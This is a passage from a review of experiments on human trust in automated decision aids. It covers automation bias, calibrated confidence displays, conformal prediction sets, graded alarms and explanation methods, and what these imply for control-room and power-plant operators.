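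Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, show that reliance can develop without a special bias towards machines. Their participants searched aerial images for a target. Before each search they chose between an automated pointer that was instant but right only 70 percent of the time and a human commander's pointer that was always right but took five seconds. A computer model that simply stored the outcomes of past choices and gave recent ones more weight matched people's choices well. Choosing the automated pointer could also be sensible. It saves five seconds and is wrong in 30 percent of searches, so it is faster on average if a wrong pointer delays the search by less than about 17 seconds. The model explains how people come to rely on a machine, but it does not show that they rely on it the right amount.

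Several of the AutoCAMS results fit the sensible-sampling view. Students without an aid misdiagnosed about 9 percent of faults, or roughly 1.7 of the 19 faults in the period when the others had help. Students with the aid got almost everything right except the final fault, averaging about 0.4 errors. They also economised reasonably, opening fewer useful but inessential readings over time while still opening nearly all the necessary ones. Their checks were 97.6 percent complete for simple faults and 91.1 percent for the hardest, as one would expect if people check less when it takes more effort. The checking score measures only completeness, so a score below 100 percent does not prove that someone checked too little.

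Other results are harder to explain with the sampling view. The AutoCAMS students who opened every reading had already done most of the work of checking, but they gained nothing from it. Defenders of the sampling view could reply that the real effort is in attending to the readings and that opening them had become a habit, but then the habit wasted time. In Skitka's flying experiment, students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though the gauges were on the same screen and they estimated that the aid was right only about 82 percent of the time, lower than its true reliability. The attention they saved did not noticeably improve their tracking of the target, although students taking part for course credit may have wanted to save effort for its own sake.

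To separate bias from sensible sampling, an experiment would have to set the costs and vary them. Suppose following wrong advice costs 100 points and a check always reveals a mistake. Participants know the tool's error rate and the price of a check:

| Tool's error rate | Price of a check | Average loss a check prevents | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 points | 1 point | Skip |
| 5% | 2 points | 5 points | Check |
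| 5% | 8 points | 5 points | Skip |
| 20% | 8 points | 20 points | Check |

Participants who sample sensibly would check the advice in the second and fourth conditions and skip checking in the others. Those with automation bias would skip too often where checking is worthwhile, and anxious participants would check too often where it isn't. Comparing participants' total points with the best possible score would show how many points they lost through mistakes, which counting how often they followed wrong advice cannot show.

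Some participants should receive the same advice, with the same error rate, from a human colleague. If they check the colleague more than the machine, the effect is specific to machine advice. The researchers should also ask participants what the readings showed, as Manzey and colleagues did, because the answer affects the remedy. Operators who skip worthwhile checks because checking is slow need a faster way to check, while those who open the readings but miss the contradiction need a display that makes it hard to overlook.

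## Experiments on showing the tool's confidence

Operators who cannot check every piece of advice need to know which advice is most likely to be wrong. A confidence display helps by giving a separate probability for each case, such as "pump seal failing, 80 percent", whereas a tool's overall accuracy is a single figure for all cases. The display is useful only if the probabilities are accurate and the operator has a better option when the probability is low.

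### Why overall accuracy is not enough

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* gives the example of an aid that is right 70 percent of the time. A user who knows it is fallible accepts half of its advice and solves the other cases alone. Deliberating over the advice has used up time, so the user gets only 40 percent of those cases right. Overall accuracy is then 55 percent, compared with the 70 percent from accepting all the advice.

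Rejecting advice helps only when the user would do better alone. Suppose a tool is right in 90 percent of familiar cases and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones, and the two are equally common, so its overall accuracy is 70 percent. An operator who is right 60 percent of the time should ignore the tool in unfamiliar cases. But an operator who gets only 45 percent of unfamiliar cases right should follow the tool every time, and gains nothing from knowing which cases are unfamiliar.

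In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8 percent of the time. Each extra point of confidence participants had in their first answer lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42 percent.

### Turning scores into probabilities

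A confidence display is calibrated if its figures match how often the tool is right. Of 100 diagnoses shown at 80 percent, about 80 should be right:

| Confidence shown | Diagnoses | Right, calibrated tool | Right, overconfident tool (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | About 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | About 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 100 | About 95 | 80 |

Engineers need many cases to check whether a tool's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated tool makes 100 diagnoses at 80 percent confidence, it could easily get anywhere from 72 to 88 right. In 20 emergencies, it could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 right, so engineers could hardly tell whether its true accuracy was 80 percent rather than 70 or 90.

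A confidence display can be calibrated and still not help an operator decide which advice to check. For example, a tool that is right 70 percent of the time could show 70 percent for every case.

A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, gives each possible diagnosis a score. A standard formula converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. These look like probabilities, but they may not match how often the diagnoses are right. Engineers can adjust them using cases they kept out of training. In a common method called temperature scaling, they divide every score z by the same number T before applying the formula:

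p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model scores a failing seal at 4, a worn bearing at 2 and a stuck valve at 1. Without adjustment (T = 1), the probabilities are 84, 11 and 4 percent. With T = 2, they are 63, 23 and 14 percent. Engineers choose the T that makes the true diagnoses in the held-out cases most probable overall. The ranking of the diagnoses stays the same, so the tool's accuracy does not change, but its confidence is more realistic.

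This adjustment can fail under distribution shift. Suppose the held-out data contain 1,000 cases with an adjusted confidence of 90 percent. The tool got 837 of the 900 calm-weather cases right and 63 of the 100 storm cases right. It was therefore right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, so the display is calibrated. In a week of storms, the display will still show 90 percent when the tool is right only 63 percent of the time. Engineers could calibrate storms separately if they had enough storm cases, but not a kind of emergency that has never appeared in the data.

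The displayed confidence can also become too low. If seal failures became ten times as common, a display adjusted to the old base rate would still show 18 percent for alerts that were now right 70 percent of the time.

People may ignore a display even when it does show that the tool has become less reliable. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants could let a drone inspect a road for potholes automatically or inspect it themselves. When the weather turned bad, an indicator showed that the automatic inspection had become much less reliable. Participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the automatic inspection, although they would have done better by hand. Groups that also received prompts to reconsider their trust were better at telling potholes from sound road, and the difference was significant with a verbal prompt. Their overall accuracy was not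 significantly higher.

### Pilots and the icing aid

Some of the best evidence for confidence displays comes from aviation. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches. Wrong advice did particular harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) then tested whether showing an aid's confidence would help.

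The aid used a neural network, a type of model that learns from data, to help pilots detect and handle ice. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. According to a summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), these pilots were less prone to automation bias, but many reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. This protected them from wrong advice but also led them to reject correct advice.

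Low-confidence advice can still be more likely right than wrong. If there are two options and low-confidence advice is right 60 percent of the time, always doing the opposite is right only 40 percent of the time. Low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence, but if there is none, the advice may still be the best guess.

The experiment is unusually relevant to operators because it tested professional pilots on a task close to their real work and measured stalls as well as opinions. But the groups were small, and flying differs from control-room work. Pilots can quickly feel whether an aircraft is responding, so they had their own evidence to use when the aid's confidence was low. A grid operator choosing between two remedies may have much less evidence of this kind.

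### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing a model's confidence can lead people to rely on it more when it is more confident, without improving their decisions. They had 72 online workers use eight facts from census data, such as age, occupation and years of education, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker made 40 predictions, answering first and then choosing between their own answer and the model's.

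Some participants saw a message that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's real accuracy. They also chose equal numbers of cases from each of five confidence bands between 50 and 100 percent, so participants saw many more uncertain cases than they would have in a random sample.

Participants who saw the model's confidence figures chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80 percent. Without the figures, participants relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. But the display did not significantly improve final accuracy.

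The main reason seems to be that people and the model struggled with the same cases. Participants alone were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent. When the model's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so the display could prevent few mistakes. The model was more accurate in every confidence band, so participants' own answers were no better even when its confidence was low.

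Zhang and colleagues also gave some participants the person's marital status and told them that the model lacked it. This made no significant difference, but the extra information may have given them little advantage. A model without marital status was 83 percent accurate on ordinary test data, compared with 84 percent for the full model.

All wrong answers in this experiment counted equally, so the best choice was always the more probable one. In a control room, some errors do more harm than others, so even an operator with no other evidence can use a confidence figure to judge whether a risk is high enough to act on.

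Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar result with 131 students who chose uncrewed vehicles for simulated missions. A simulated aid recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent.

| Students who saw confidence labels | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
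|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |

The labels changed how much students relied on the aid but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. With or without labels, they chose the right vehicle about 84 or 85 percent of the time. They had been right about 83 percent of the time while practicing without the aid, so there was little to gain. Someone who accepted all the high-confidence advice and decided the other cases alone would have been right only about 86 or 87 percent of the time.

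The format in which a tool shows its confidence may matter less than what people can do with the information. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two papers by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an aid to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. Their use of the aid did not improve when it showed its confidence as a numerical rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1.

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, asked 41 students to find targets in radar images shown for one second. A simulated aid then gave the probability of a target as 75, 50 or 25 percent, and these figures were correct. With clear images, students reported a target in about 77, 52 and 34 percent of cases respectively. At 75 percent confidence, they reported targets in 63 percent of the empty images, compared with 36 percent without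 the aid.

Some increase in false alarms is sensible when a target is more likely, but the students did not use the figure well. In the 75 percent cases, their averages imply that they were right about 70 percent of the time, but they could have reached 75 percent by reporting a target every time.

### Overconfident displays

A display with badly calibrated confidence figures can be worse than accurate figures used poorly, because people seldom notice that the figures are wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants with an overconfident AI followed wrong advice 41 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those whose AI was well calibrated. Only 26 percent of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too high.

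Operators may also check advice less when a tool often shows high confidence. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, simulated a security operations centre, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks. Participants sorted a stream of alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Runs of high-confidence recommendations made them shift more quickly towards accepting advice automatically, while more varied confidence seemed to keep them deliberating. They also accepted advice more readily when it was worded assertively.

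The setting resembles a control room more closely than income prediction does, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives no sample size or statistical tests, and not all participants were professional analysts. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the effect of frequent high confidence is hard to separate from practice or tiredness, which also increase during a session. A stronger experiment would randomly assign people to different mixes of confidence levels while keeping the advice the same.

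People can still misjudge risk when a tool shows them accurate probabilities. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a tool that showed the probability of hazardous weather along a flight path. The most accurate version reduced the error in participants' own probability estimates by 41 percent compared with no tool, but their estimates remained much less well calibrated than the tool's. A version closer to the quality of current forecasts reduced it by only 7 percent. The participants were not pilots, and the paper recommends repeating the research with pilots and developing training before such tools enter cockpits.

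### Sets of answers and withheld answers

A tool can show every diagnosis that remains plausible instead of one diagnosis with a probability. Conformal prediction can build this set so that it contains the right diagnosis at a chosen rate.

Suppose engineers have 99 past pump faults that they did not use to train the model, and want sets of diagnoses that contain the true one at least 90 percent of the time. They look up the probability the model gave the true diagnosis for each past fault, then sort these probabilities from highest to lowest. The 90th is 15 percent, so for a new fault the tool lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15 percent. The set contains one diagnosis if the probabilities are 84, 11 and 5 percent, and three if they are 45, 30, 20 and 5 percent.

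This works even if the model's original probabilities are badly calibrated, because the engineers set the cutoff from actual results. But the guarantee can fail if new faults don't resemble past ones (distribution shift). It also holds only on average. Sets could contain the right answer 95 percent of the time in routine cases and 50 percent of the time in emergencies, and still meet the 90 percent target if emergencies were rare.

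*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested these sets of possible answers on 450 paid participants, who did three tasks, including recognising objects in photographs. One group had no help, another saw sets of a fixed size, and a third saw conformal sets, which were larger when the model was less certain. Both kinds of set contained the right answer equally often, but participants were more accurate with conformal sets in all three tasks. The conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size showed how uncertain the model was, so either feature could explain the benefit.

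That experiment did not compare sets with calibrated probabilities, which may be more useful to an operator. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no well-defined best way for a person to use a conformal set. For example, if the set contains a failing seal, a worn bearing and a stuck valve, an operator doesn't know which to inspect first. With a probability for each fault, the operator could also consider how long each inspection takes and how much damage each fault could do.

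A tool can also abstain, or withhold its answer, when its confidence is below a cutoff. The tool that is right in 90 percent of familiar cases and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones could show advice only for the familiar cases. Its advice would be right 90 percent of the time, but operators would handle half of all cases without help. During a storm, the tool might withhold advice just as the operators' workload rose.

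Abstention also discards information, since a diagnosis with a 50 percent probability can be a good place to start when there are ten possible faults. An alerting tool's screen must distinguish "no assessment" from "no problem found", or operators may take silence to mean there is no problem when the tool has not assessed the case. A tool that abstains when its confidence is low may also fail to abstain in unfamiliar conditions, where its confidence may be inaccurate.

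### Alarms graded by likelihood

A likelihood alarm uses different signals for probable and merely possible problems. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested one on 60 people who were not control-room staff. In a simulated chemical plant, the participants ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. One version had a single red alarm. The other raised the same number of alerts but divided them into red alarms, which were right 88 percent of the time, and less reliable amber warnings.

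When participants could not check the product themselves, those with the graded system acted on 99 percent of red alarms and 31 percent of amber warnings. Those with the single alarm acted on about two-thirds of its alerts and made more wrong decisions. When participants could check, both groups made equally few mistakes, but the graded system saved its users work. They checked only 37 percent of red alarms, while users of the single alarm checked 92 percent of its alerts. The graded system's users also completed more chemical orders.

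In this experiment, checking was quick and always revealed the truth, and faults were much more common than most emergencies are. In four experiments on cockpit traffic alerts, Colcombe found that grading the alerts did not make up for the harm that a low alarm threshold did to pilots' other tasks.

More grades do not always help. Most students who used a four-grade version in the simulated plant ignored the lowest warnings. Students with an ordinary alarm set to a stricter threshold missed the fewest faults. Their alarm missed more faults, but they made up for this by acting on nearly every alert.

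The best threshold therefore depends on how operators respond. The more sensitive version of the seal tool is better only if operators act on every alert. If the share of alerts they act on matches the share they expect to be right, the stricter version leads to about 5,900 units of harm, compared with 8,700 for the sensitive one.

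## Experiments on explanations

A confidence figure can indicate that a diagnosis is doubtful, but it does not show what the diagnosis is based on or which gauge to check, so designers add explanations. Most experiments have not found that explanations calibrate trust, although many designers expect operators who can see the reasons for advice to be able to tell good advice from bad. The clearest exceptions are tasks where the explanation gives people a quick way to check the answer.

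### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the model's average output and works out how far each input moved it. Suppose a tool receives two readings from a pump, both of them high:

| Readings included | Probability of a failing seal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Vibration only | 30% |
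| Temperature only | 20% |
| Both | 70% |

Vibration adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second. SHAP averages the two orders, so vibration gets 35 points. Temperature adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it gets 25. The starting value of 10 plus the two shares equals the output of 70. With hundreds of readings, there are too many orders to try, so the software approximates.

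If the vibration sensor has come loose and the seal is intact, the diagnosis is wrong, but the attribution is still faithful because the vibration reading did contribute 35 points. A faithful account of a model's reasoning is therefore not evidence that its output is right, though it may still help by showing the operator which sensor to check.

A tool can also show similar past cases. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe a dashboard they built to do this for a coal-fired power station in Boxberg, Germany. If the last similar anomaly came from a clogged coal mill, the operator can send someone there first. The matches show which cases the software groups together, but two different faults can produce similar readings. The dashboard also uses a separate model to group cases, so the matches reveal little about how the anomaly detector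 works.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "with vibration 20 percent lower, the diagnosis would have been a worn bearing". It shows where the model's boundary between two answers lies, but that boundary may be in the wrong place. Dix and colleagues used a simpler, related method. Their dashboard plots a sensor's actual trend beside the trend the model predicts for normal operation. If the station starts burning a different grade of coal, the predicted trend may be out of date.

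A rule such as "high vibration and rising temperature mean a failing seal" is the tool's complete reasoning if the tool actually runs on it. If software derives the rule from a neural network afterwards, it only approximates the network's reasoning. A causal plant model also describes how a fault spreads from one component to another. PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compares sensor readings with physical equations for heat and flow. Each mismatch points to certain sensors or components, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the fault. Engineers fit some of PRO-AID's parameters to data, but it is not a typical learned model. Its explanation is the reasoning that produced the diagnosis, but the diagnosis could still be wrong if the engineers left the real fault out of their list of possible faults.

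Language models can explain a diagnostic tool's findings in words. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to the diagnostic tool PRO-AID. Staff at a liquid sodium facility then added a 10-degree error to one temperature sensor. GPT-4 correctly named the faulty sensor and explained why the other possible faults did not fit. Its text about a healthy sensor was more confusing, because it described the readings as becoming less consistent but concluded that the sensor was operating normally. Only the parts of an explanation that a language model takes from the diagnostic tool reveal anything about that tool. The rest may be plausible but invented, so Dave and colleagues restricted the information GPT-4 could use.

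### The argument that explanations calibrate trust

An explanation can stop an operator from following wrong advice only if four things are true:

1. The explanation differs between right and wrong outputs.
2. The operator can see the difference.
3. The operator has time to look and finds it worth the effort.
4. The operator then changes course.

An explanation leads an operator to reject wrong advice only when all four conditions hold, which happens less often than any one of them holds. If each condition held 80 percent of the time when the earlier ones did, explanations would lead operators to reject only about 41 percent of wrong advice. Rejecting wrong advice also helps only if the operator has a better course of action.

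### Explanations of wrong answers

Some explanations look equally convincing whether the output is right or wrong. In the student dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the software listed the three facts about a student that best fitted the prediction, so wrong predictions also came with supporting reasons. The explanations had no significant effect on how much wrong advice people accepted.

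Simplifying an explanation can make this problem worse. In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulated nuclear plant to recognise 15 kinds of abnormal event from 391 readings. Their software scores each reading's relevance to the diagnosis. It then uses a causal model of the plant to find paths along which the event could spread, and shows only the components on the path with the highest total score. In two of the three case studies, this removed the essential service water system, which had been among the main causes in the raw scores.

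The researchers wanted to avoid confusing operators. But the network had used readings from that system, and its reliance on physically implausible evidence could be a useful warning. The filter also starts from the diagnosed event, so even if the diagnosis is wrong, the screen can show a physically coherent path that supports it.

Shin and colleagues tested the scores by replacing up to ten of the highest-scoring readings with normal values and measuring how far the network's accuracy fell. This is a reasonable test of faithfulness, but it does not show whether explanations differ between right and wrong diagnoses. The network was more than 99.9 percent accurate on the simulated test events, so there were almost no wrong diagnoses to compare.

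Shin and Lee, in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, propose using a second classifier to predict from the relevance scores whether the diagnosis is trustworthy, so the operator does not have to judge this from the scores. The method can work only if wrong diagnoses produce a recognisable pattern in the scores. An unfamiliar emergency might produce a pattern that was not in the second classifier's training data either.

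### Noticing a bad explanation

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people whose own accuracy is close to the AI's. They recruited 1,626 people online, but many failed the screening, which left about 100 in each group. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission questions, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

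On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. When the words behind the answer were also highlighted, people were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

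The overall figures combine two opposite effects. Explanations tended to improve people's accuracy when the AI was right, but they reduced accuracy on the beer reviews and law school questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations of the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 percent even on the cases it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews anyway, and so learned to rely on it less.

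The law school questions were an especially hard test because the researchers wrote a short argument for every answer option, using the same tone and similar length for right and wrong options. Someone who could not solve a question unaided would have had little chance of seeing that the argument for a wrong option was bad. A language model's explanation of a wrong diagnosis could be as polished as these arguments.

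Guo and colleagues' reanalysis traced most of the loss on the law school questions to people following the AI on the wrong questions, rather than following it too often. So the explanations failed mainly because they did not help people tell good advice from bad. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not help people do this either.

### The cost of checking

Explanations can help when they make the AI's answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For some groups, the software also highlighted the AI's path through the maze. A path to a wrong exit always went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

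The researchers ran five studies with 731 people. In the first, highlighting the path did not clearly change over-reliance in small or medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, where solving the maze unaided took much more effort than following a line. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, even though they described the same path. People also followed wrong advice less often when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

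In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice. But only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each. Even if their decisions were independent, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of over-reliance would be about 6 percent.

These results fit the rule that a check is worth making when it saves more time than it takes. For the grid tool that makes one wrong recommendation in 200, a two-minute check took more time than it saved. If an explanation shortened the check to one minute, the operator would lose about 1,150 minutes to checks and missed mistakes over 1,000 recommendations, compared with 1,500 without checking. An explanation that takes a minute to read but doesn't shorten the two-minute check increases the time lost.

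*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Fok and Weld consider the explanation's faithfulness to the model largely irrelevant for this purpose, although it matters to engineers looking for faults in the model. They listed 29 results from earlier research. In all five where the explanation helped people verify the answer, people working with AI did better than people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence.

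That pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Most of the five successes involved mazes, trivia or reading questions, where people can confirm the answer from a path or a passage of text. Fok and Weld also think few decisions can be verified so easily, however good the explanation.

In some control-room tasks, an explanation can help the operator check the tool's advice. If a grid tool recommends reconnecting lines, it can show the resulting flow on every line, and the operator can look for an overload. This helps most if the flows come from the grid simulator rather than the model that made the recommendation. The operator would learn that the remedy works, but not that it is the best one. A diagnosis is usually harder to verify. A tool can list the readings that most influenced its diagnosis of a pump fault, but someone would still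 have to open the pump to confirm it.

### Making people think first

People may also ignore an explanation that would have helped them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting advice. They analysed data from 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient, so the on-screen ingredient list left it out.

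Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. These three methods did not differ significantly, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | (no advice) | 64% | 48% |

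Thinking first reduced over-reliance, but on meals where the AI's advice was wrong, people still did much worse than they would have without any AI. People who rejected the advice often still made a mistake: among those who saw it at once, 27 percent rejected the wrong ingredient but chose another wrong one. Making people think first made no significant difference to accuracy across all meals.

Every group that received advice also received an explanation, so these results cannot show whether the explanations made people over-rely on the advice or whether advice alone would have done so. They do show that people may not use a visible clue to an error. People who were asked to think first also found the system more complex, which matters in a control room, where operators would use it every day.

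Later results on having people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice are mixed. Spillner and colleagues found the opposite effect on over-reliance, but they also describe an earlier experiment in which veterinary radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often. That experiment tested professionals, but agreeing less often is an improvement only if the advice they rejected was mostly wrong.

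Explanations also affected people's reported trust without a matching effect on their behavior. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who decided before seeing the advice rated their trust at 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. People who saw the advice at once reported lower trust with explanations (3.09) than without (3.25). Measuring only operators' trust could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation, depending on when it appeared.

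### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to either comparison.

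People's own skill mattered more. Where people were better than the AI, working together beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. One of the experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. On bird pictures, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust advice about it. If so, experienced operators may get more from explanations than the novices in most of these experiments did, although the analysis did not test that directly.

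The same researchers later reported a more favourable result in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But among the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people working with the AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

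Larger gains over unaided people do not show that explanations calibrate trust. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time could accept everything from an AI that is right 80 percent of the time and gain 20 percentage points without spotting any of its errors. Explanations that only made people agree with the AI more often would also produce gains whenever the AI was more accurate than they were. The comparison is also exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

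### Explanations in power plants

Industrial projects have built several explanation systems for operators but have seldom measured whether the systems improve decisions. Dix and colleagues, from the engineering company ABB and the power company LEAG, came closest to doing so. They used ten years of data from a 900-megawatt unit at Boxberg, where four or five operators work each shift. A neural network learned normal operation and flags readings it cannot reproduce well. A dashboard then shows similar anomalies, each signal's share of the anomaly, actual and expected trends, and related alarms.

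In September 2023, the team showed the dashboard to operators at a training centre and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months to about 40 years. All five found the dashboard very helpful, and they rated the chart of signal contributions highest because it would show where to send a field operator. They also liked seeing the actual and expected trends together, because on their existing screens they had to look up a sensor's limits in one part of the control system and compare them with a graph in another. Showing related alarms on the same screen would save a similar search.

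These comments fit the evidence that easy checking helps, and they come from people who know the job. But the tool ran on stored data, and nobody measured whether the operators could tell real anomalies from false ones. High ratings are weak evidence of better decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, 70 percent of people who saw high-quality explanations rated the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence, yet the explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy. A stronger test at Boxberg would give operators a mixture of real and false anomalies, with and without the explanations, and record their judgements and how long they took.

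The operators also worried about a button for confirming or rejecting an anomaly. If a "chronic dissenter" rejected everything and engineers retrained the model on those answers, the model would stop flagging real problems. Developers could make the tool worse by treating operators' reactions to explanations as correct labels.

The nuclear projects provide even less evidence about operators. Shin and colleagues present their filtered explanations as a way to foster trust, but they tested the software on simulated faults without human participants and recommend a usability evaluation. Shin and Lee also aim to increase trust, but they report no trial with operators in their abstract. Dave and colleagues demonstrated their system on one injected fault without measuring how an operator would respond.

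Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a display that may be easier to verify. It shows the leading diagnosis, and the operator can open a list of alternatives with a confidence figure for each. It also warns of faulty sensors and shows whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching abnormal operating procedure, which is meant to prevent an emergency. An operator can compare those conditions with the diagnosis without understanding the neural network. This could expose a wrong diagnosis, unless several faults share the same conditions or a bad sensor affects both the diagnosis and the check. Cho and Lee leave tests of accuracy, response time and operators' awareness of the situation to future work.

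### Evaluative AI

Most of these systems recommend an answer and then explain it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", in which the tool gives evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to skin images, showing the evidence for and against each possible cancer diagnosis. Miller would keep existing explanation methods, such as feature attributions and similar cases, because they can provide this evidence, but people would use them to compare options instead of judging one answer.

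One way to produce such evidence is to calculate its weight:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the option is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a pump's fault is a failing seal. A leak detector responds in 60 percent of seal failures and 6 percent of other faults, so a response multiplies the odds of a seal failure by ten. The pump's temperature is normal in 20 percent of seal failures and 80 percent of other faults, so a normal reading divides the odds by four. The weights of the two readings are the base-10 logarithms of these factors, about +1.0 and −0.6. They add up to +0.4, so together the readings multiply the odds by 2.5, provided they are independent once the fault is known.

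The operator can now see that the temperature counts against a seal failure, which a tool designed to justify that diagnosis might not have shown. But the percentages still come from a model or its training data, and distribution shift can make them wrong. The evidence for and against a diagnosis may also look balanced even when all of it comes from the same faulty sensor.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a weight-of-evidence tool. People made more accurate decisions with it than with either a conventional recommendation or an explanation alone, and they relied less on the tool. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. The experiment measured decisions, so it is better evidence than operators' ratings, but it did not take place in a control room.

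Explaining more than one answer may not improve decisions if the tool still recommends one. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's two leading answers was not significantly better than explaining only its preferred answer. An adaptive version that explained the alternative only when the AI's confidence was low made people agree less with doubtful advice, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy either. Evaluative AI removes the recommendation altogether, but this also removes a useful shortcut when the tool is right.

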